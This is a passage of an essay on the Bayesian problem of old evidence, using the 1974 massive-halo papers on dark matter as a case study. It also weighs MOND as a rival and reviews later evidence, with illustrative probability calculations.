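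Let T be the claim that the correct theory is unified, and let F be the discovery of a unified theory that fits the known data. They call a theory viable, rather than correct, if it would agree with all the data that anyone could collect in its field. Let u be the probability that some unified theory would fit the known data even if the correct theory were not unified. They assume that F tells us nothing about T beyond the fact that such a theory exists, which gives

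P(T|F) = P(T) / [P(T) + P(not-T) × u]

If u is 1, finding a unified theory is no surprise and the probability of T doesn't change. In their example, T has a prior of 2/11, or 0.18. If u is 0.1, F raises this to 0.69. The probability that the particular theory found is correct is slightly lower, 0.66, because there may be other undiscovered unified theories. They warn that this reduction can be much larger, since finding one unified theory sometimes shows people how to build many more.

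Their most definite figures come from particle physics. Grand unified theories treat three of the fundamental forces as aspects of a single force, but they work only if the known particles fit certain mathematical patterns. The particles do fit, though physicists have estimated that they had only about a 3.2 per cent chance of doing so. Someone who had given grand unification a probability of 0.03 should therefore raise it to 0.49.

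This proposal deals with old evidence better than mutual information does. Even if a person is certain of all the known facts, u can be below 1, because the person may not have worked out which theories would fit them. Discovering a unified theory can then raise a credence even when the mutual information of the facts is 0. A logically omniscient person, however, would know from the start whether any unified theory fitted the data. Castellani and colleagues acknowledge that they have to give up the idealisation of logical omniscience, as Garber did.

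Whether the halo hypothesis benefits depends on u. Suppose a cosmologist in 1973 thought there was a 0.2 chance that the correct explanation of the two anomalies was unified. The appearance of a unified explanation should have raised this to 0.71 if u was 0.1, but only to 0.22 if u was 0.9. The higher value of u seems more realistic for halos in general, because their mass, size and shape were all adjustable, and almost any excess of gravity can be explained by putting unseen matter in the right place. Castellani and colleagues say the same about conspiracy theories, which are so flexible that their success in unifying a great many events is unsurprising.

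A hypothesis that fixed the mass and size of halos in advance would have had a much lower u, but both groups worked out the mass from the known motions. A cosmologist estimating u after reading the papers would also have had to judge how surprising their explanation was while already knowing about it.

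## Whether the 1974 case illustrates the problem or escapes it

Like Einstein's paper on Mercury, the two 1974 papers argued for a theory from measurements others had already made. But by 1915 astronomers had accepted the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, Einstein's formula contained nothing he could adjust, and the main rival explanations had failed. The case for halos was weaker in all these respects, and the proposed answers to Glymour's problem lead to different conclusions about it.

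| Position | What gained support | Where the support came from | Is the case a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glymour's derivation, with both anomalies certain | Nothing | Nowhere | Yes |
| The reply that the data were uncertain | Massive halos | Flat rotation curves and missing mass in clusters, both still in doubt | Less of one |
| Howson, in his early and late work | Massive halos | The motions, judged without assuming them | No, if we can estimate the probabilities |
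| Garber and Sprenger | Massive halos | The discovery that halos account for the motions | Not if someone discovered this in 1974 |
| Wenmackers and Romeijn | A newly formulated halo hypothesis | The motions, once the hypothesis has a prior | Yes, in choosing the prior |
| Worrall | A particular halo mass, and halos in general if some data tested that mass | Data that fixed the mass, and data that tested it | No, but fitting limits the support |
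| Allzén | Massive halos | A new link between the anomalies | Only in appearance |

Whether the 1974 case illustrates the old-evidence problem or escapes it depends on how certain the data were, what the two groups learned, how much they adjusted the halo to fit the data, and whether another theory could explain the same motions.

### Were the data certain?

Glymour's derivation applies only to evidence with a probability of 1, or close to it. Allzén describes both anomalies as "known and largely uncontested" before 1974. That description fits the fast motions in clusters better than the flat rotation curves. A Cambridge group had found a declining curve for Andromeda. According to de Swart and colleagues, astronomers could also still fit the long curves with models in which speeds eventually fall, as they do in the solar system. David Rogstad and Seth Shostak, who had published five of the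 flat curves, warned that "any extrapolation of the total mass" was very uncertain.

The doubts lasted for years. Albert Bosma, a radio astronomer at Groningen, told de Swart that when he showed Gérard de Vaucouleurs in 1976 how far the hydrogen extended in one galaxy, de Vaucouleurs "just walked away".

With clusters, the galaxies' speeds were old evidence in the strict sense, but the missing mass was a disputed conclusion from them.

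Suppose an astronomer in 1974 has a credence of 0.2 in massive halos and 0.6 in the claim that rotation curves really stay flat. If halos exist, flat curves have a probability of 0.9. Then

P(halos|flat curves) = 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.3

This is higher than 0.2, so flat curves confirm halos by the usual definition, and the astronomer doesn't have to set any knowledge aside. But neither group measured a rotation curve in 1974, so no new observation raised the credence in flat curves from 0.6 to 1. The astronomer's credence in halos should have stayed at 0.2 until better measurements arrived.

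Doubt about the data therefore helps with the static problem, because it shows how a familiar claim can still count as evidence. It doesn't explain why the papers should have made anyone more confident. It also shifts part of the problem from the data to reports of the data. An astronomer who doubts that the curves are flat may still be certain that Roberts and Rots reported flat ones. The credence of 0.6 already reflects that report, so the report can't raise it again.

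### What did the two groups learn?

In November 1915 Einstein learned, by a difficult calculation, that his theory implied a fact he already knew. The connection between halos and flat rotation curves is much easier to see. Anyone who had thought of a halo whose mass grows in proportion to its radius could have worked it out in a minute, so rotation curves can't have added much support through the kind of discovery Garber describes. It was less obvious how far halos would reduce the discrepancy in clusters, and the Estonians had to estimate the mass of their coronas to find out.

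The idea of unseen mass around galaxies wasn't entirely new either. In 1970 Kenneth Freeman had suggested that two galaxies contained undetected matter, in an appendix to a paper on galactic discs. The connection with clusters also had a precedent. *Piecing the Puzzle*, a chapter of Gianfranco Bertone and Dan Hooper's history of dark matter, describes a 1963 paper in which Arrigo Finzi cited Zwicky's work on clusters, Andromeda's rotation and the mass of the Milky Way, and argued that they had a common explanation. Other scientists largely ignored the paper, which received only about 50 citations in 50 years.

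Allzén allows for such precedents by claiming only that no link between the anomalies was stable and widely endorsed before 1974. That is accurate, but it means that structural novelty, in his sense, depends on what an astronomer had read. Anyone who had read Finzi already knew that both anomalies might have the same cause, while most astronomers had not read him and could learn this from the 1974 papers.

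Some of the evidence was new to many readers as well. A fact that specialists in clusters had known for decades could be news to specialists in rotation curves, and vice versa. According to de Swart, Einasto, for example, presented the idea of coronas at a meeting in Athens in 1972, got a lukewarm response, and went looking for more data. He discovered the long-standing problem with clusters only then, in the international literature.

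If this account is right, the cluster discrepancy was not old evidence for Einasto. He already had the hypothesis when he learned of the discrepancy, which it helped to explain, so he could conditionalize on the new fact. Peebles, however, had already discussed the stability of clusters in his 1971 textbook. The discrepancy could therefore pose Glymour's problem for Peebles but not for Einasto.

The papers also combined several kinds of measurement. Alar Toomre told de Swart that any one piece of evidence was "somewhat shaky", but that it was different when five of them pointed the same way.

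Suppose each of five methods has a 0.8 probability of indicating extra mass if halos exist, and a 0.5 probability if they don't. If one method indicates extra mass, that result favours halos by a factor of only 1.6. If all five do, and their errors are independent, the factor is 1.6⁵, or about 10. But the estimates from pairs and from groups of galaxies both assume that gravity holds the galaxies together, so their errors may not be independent. Counting the two as one method reduces the factor to 1.6⁴, or about 6.6.

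An astronomer who had already given all five methods their full weight would gain nothing from seeing them in one diagram. But one who had considered only rotation curves would gain most of this support from the papers in the ordinary way, by learning about the other measurements.

The hypothesis also had an unusual source for its prior. Many cosmologists wanted unseen mass because they hoped the universe was closed, a reason unrelated to the motions of galaxies. In 1972 the physicist Steven Weinberg wrote that if the universe's density was near the critical value, most of the matter had to be "somewhere outside the normal galaxies". A prior based on this argument doesn't count the anomalies twice.

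That makes the prior independent but not well founded. The wish for a closed universe was partly philosophical, and it gave no reason to put the mass in halos instead of spreading it through the space between galaxies. Einasto's prior is harder to defend against the charge of counting evidence twice, because Andromeda's rotation led him to the corona.

### Did the groups fit the halo to the data?

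The simplest halo has two adjustable quantities, how fast its mass grows with distance and the radius at which it ends. A flat rotation curve determines the first but barely constrains the second.

The largest mass the Princeton group took from rotation curves was 0.25 × 10¹² Suns within 30 kpc. If a galaxy's halo ended there, that would be its total mass. If the halo's mass kept growing at the same rate with distance out to 1,000 kpc, the scale of the small groups of galaxies in the same paper, the total would be 8.3 × 10¹² Suns. Flat rotation curves therefore allowed any total between these two, which differ by a factor of 33. The small groups gave about 2 × 10¹² Suns per galaxy, which corresponds to a halo that ends at 240 kpc, but many other results would also have fit the rotation curves.

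To see how much this agreement is worth, suppose that every doubling of the halo's radius between 30 and 1,000 kpc is equally probable. The chance that the total mass falls within a factor of two of 2 × 10¹² is then

log 4 / log 33 = 0.40

Suppose also that if there are no halos, the small groups could indicate any mass from 0.1 × 10¹² to 100 × 10¹² Suns per galaxy, with every doubling again equally probable. The chance of a result in the same interval is then log 4 / log 1,000, or 0.20, so the agreement favours halos by a factor of 2. Longer rotation curves would have tightened the check only slightly. According to a 1987 review in Europhysics News, the mass in some galaxies grows in proportion to radius out to about 80 kpc. Curves of that length would raise the factor to about 2.7.

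These figures are invented, like the ones for Mercury, but they show a difference between the cases. For Mercury, physicists with quite different opinions would all get a large Bayes factor. Rotation curves predicted the masses of galaxies in groups only to within a factor of 33. The motions still supported halos by Howson's methods, but reasonable people could disagree about whether the support was substantial.

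The Princeton paper contained a better test. If rotation curves determine how fast the mass grows with radius and small groups determine where the halo ends, the model has nothing left to adjust. It then gives a large spiral a total mass of 2 × 10¹² Suns, the same mass that Andromeda's approach implied for the Milky Way. On Worrall's view, this agreement supports the general idea of halos as well as a particular mass. The support isn't strong, because the Andromeda estimate was very uncertain and Page's much lower mass for pairs doesn't fit the same model.

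The Estonians separated fitting from testing more. They estimated the coronas' mass from pairs of galaxies, then considered what such coronas would do in clusters. Allzén reports that the coronas raised the mass-to-light ratio to about 100 for spiral galaxies and at least 120 for ellipticals. Ostriker puts the ratios for the giant clusters Zwicky had studied at roughly 300 to 1,000, while the 1987 review gives 200 as typical for well-studied clusters.

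Einasto put the mass-to-light ratio of the stars in ellipticals at no more than 30. A cluster of ellipticals with a ratio of 200 therefore had nearly seven times the mass that its stars could supply, but less than twice the mass it would have if its galaxies had coronas. The gap remained larger for Zwicky's clusters, which justifies the cautious wording about clusters in *Dynamic evidence on massive coronas of galaxies*.

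This was a real test, because smaller coronas would have made hardly any difference to clusters. But Burbidge's objection weakens it. If gravity held neither the pairs nor the clusters together, astronomers would have overestimated both masses for the same reason, and the two results could agree even if there were no coronas.

### Which rivals should count?

The argument from unification depends on the assumption that nothing connects the two anomalies if halos don't exist. With that assumption, the Bayes factor for halos in the earlier example was 0.41/0.25, or 1.64. Suppose instead that half the probability of not-h belongs to a rival theory that links the anomalies just as well as halos do. The anomalies don't favor halos over that rival. The probability of both anomalies given not-h rises from 0.25 to 0.33, which lowers the Bayes factor for halos to 1.24.

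Such a rival already existed in 1974. Finzi had suggested that at large distances gravity might weaken as r^(−3/2), more slowly than Newton's r^(−2). Orbital speeds would then fall only as r^(−1/4). If the change began at 10 kpc, a speed of 225 kilometres per second there would drop to 171 at 30 kpc, compared with 130 under Newton's law. Astronomers who applied Newton's law to these motions would wrongly conclude that the enclosed mass grew as the square root of the distance. Between 10 and 1,000 kpc they would find a tenfold increase, about what both groups reported.

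Finzi's law doesn't give perfectly flat curves. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed a theory that does, later known as MOND (modified Newtonian dynamics). It changes the relation between force and acceleration when the acceleration a is far below a new constant, a₀. One version of the relation appears in *Dark Matter: Explanatory Unification and Historical Continuity*, a 2024 paper by Allzén:

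F = ma² / (a + a₀)

When a is very small, this is close to ma²/a₀. Setting it equal to Newton's gravitational force, GMm/r², and using v²/r for the acceleration of a circular orbit gives

v⁴ = GMa₀

The radius cancels out, so the speed is the same at every large distance. Visible matter alone can then produce a flat rotation curve. For a galaxy with 1.2 × 10¹¹ Suns of visible matter and a speed of 225 kilometres per second, a₀ must be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared.

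Clusters are harder for MOND to explain. According to the same relation, astronomers who use Newton's law overestimate a mass by a factor of 1 + a₀/a. In a cluster where galaxies move at 1,000 kilometres per second about 1,000 kpc from the centre, a is about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². With the value of a₀ from the galaxy, the factor is about 6. Zwicky's discrepancy was more than 10, so MOND would explain much of it but leave some mass missing. Allzén quotes a critic who makes a stronger claim, that MOND "can't account for cluster dark matter".

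The Estonian coronas also left part of the discrepancy in clusters unexplained. But a supporter of halos can make the halos larger, whereas the same a₀ has to work for every galaxy and every cluster. The clusters are therefore better evidence against MOND than against halos. MOND also deserves more credit than halos when it gets a galaxy's rotation right, because it doesn't need a separate halo for each galaxy. Milgrom complained that the alternative required many ad hoc assumptions about where the hidden mass was.

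MOND was not proposed until 1983, and in an influential 1979 review Sandra Faber and John Gallagher found "no generally valid alternative explanation" for flat rotation curves. Eva and Hartmann's model depends on whether a theory is the only adequate explanation, so MOND's appearance should have reduced confidence in halos. Using the figures from the earlier example, if the credence that halos are the only adequate explanation falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the credence in halos falls from 0.59 to 0.45, with no new observation. If support is a timeless relation, it stayed the same in 1983, and astronomers merely discovered that the motions supported halos less than they had thought.

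The history of solar-system astronomy doesn't favour either kind of explanation. Allzén mentions physicists who cite the orbits of Uranus and Mercury as early arguments for dark matter, but only the orbit of Uranus led astronomers to an unseen planet.

### Why dark matter prevailed

MOND attracted few supporters. Antoniou (2025), in *Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?*, gives three reasons. Dark matter seemed able to solve more problems, including the stability of discs and the growth of galaxies from small irregularities in the early universe. It was also compatible with general relativity, which had passed many tests by the end of the 1970s, while Milgrom's first version of MOND violated conservation of momentum. Finally, physicists could search for dark matter particles, but Milgrom admitted in 1983 that he couldn't suggest a feasible laboratory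 experiment to test MOND.

Antoniou presents these as reasons to pursue a hypothesis, which need not be reasons to believe it, though some are both. A hypothesis that accounts for more facts has higher likelihoods, and one that fits well-tested physics deserves a higher prior. But being easy to test makes a hypothesis more useful to work on, not more probable. So the number of physicists who worked on dark matter in the 1980s is a poor guide to how strongly the evidence supported it.

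One of the added problems was that the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, is remarkably smooth. Astronomers found this soon after they discovered the radiation. Peebles had calculated that ordinary matter could have formed today's galaxies only if the early universe had been less smooth, which would have left larger variations in the radiation. Around 1980, he and others realised that a different kind of matter, which hardly interacted with light, could have started to clump earlier. By then, physicists had known for more than a decade that the radiation was smooth, so using that fact to support the new kind of matter raises Glymour's problem again.

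### What later evidence added

Some of the strongest evidence for unseen mass came after 1974 and so doesn't raise the old-evidence problem. In 1978 Vera Rubin's team reported that the rotation curves of bright spiral galaxies stayed flat as far as 50 kpc from the centre. Bosma's thesis added more flat curves that year, measured by radio. Rubin's team cited both 1974 papers and called their result a "necessary but not sufficient condition for massive halos".

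If halos have the mass that the 1974 papers gave them, flat curves should have a probability close to 1, and falling curves would have counted heavily against halos. But other hypotheses also allow flat curves. If the probability of flat curves without halos was 0.5, observing them supports halos by a factor of about 2. The observations came after the hypothesis, so ordinary conditionalization applies. In the example with a credence of 0.6 in flat curves, results like these would have raised the astronomer's credence in halos from 0.2 to about 0.3.

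They came too late to explain why the first scientists were convinced. De Swart thinks the idea of missing mass became widely accepted about four years after 1974, and that many scientists already believed it by the time Rubin became influential. But in a passage that Allzén quotes, Rubin recalled that many astronomers still hoped to avoid dark matter in 1977.

Later observations did more to separate dark matter from modified gravity. In the early 1990s the COBE satellite detected tiny variations in the microwave background, and the WMAP satellite later measured them in detail. The variations were about the size needed for galaxies to form with the help of cold dark matter, meaning slow-moving particles that interact very weakly. Antoniou treats this as a successful prediction.

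In 2006 astronomers studied the Bullet Cluster using gravitational lensing, which reveals mass by how it bends light from more distant objects. They found most of the mass in a different place from most of the visible matter, which is hard to explain if visible matter produces all the gravity. Antoniou reports that many physicists consider this finding the most conclusive evidence for dark matter.

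The later observations support the general claim that galaxies contain far more mass than we can see, but not everything the two groups believed in 1974. The Princeton group thought its halos might consist of faint stars, whereas the modern theory requires something other than ordinary matter. The observations also can't show that the 1974 arguments were strong, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion.

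No experiment has yet detected the particles directly. In his 2024 paper, Allzén recounts that Dan Hooper bet in 2005 that physicists would find them within a decade, and lost. After more than 30 years, experiments have ruled out many of the most promising candidates. In January 2026 Allzén wrote that every attempt to detect dark matter, except through gravity, had still failed.

How much the failed searches count against dark matter depends on how likely they were to find it if it exists. For someone who put that chance at 60 per cent, the failure has a Bayes factor of 0.4, which would lower odds of 100 to 1 in favour of dark matter to 40 to 1. The failure counts much more heavily against the specific particles that these experiments were most likely to find.
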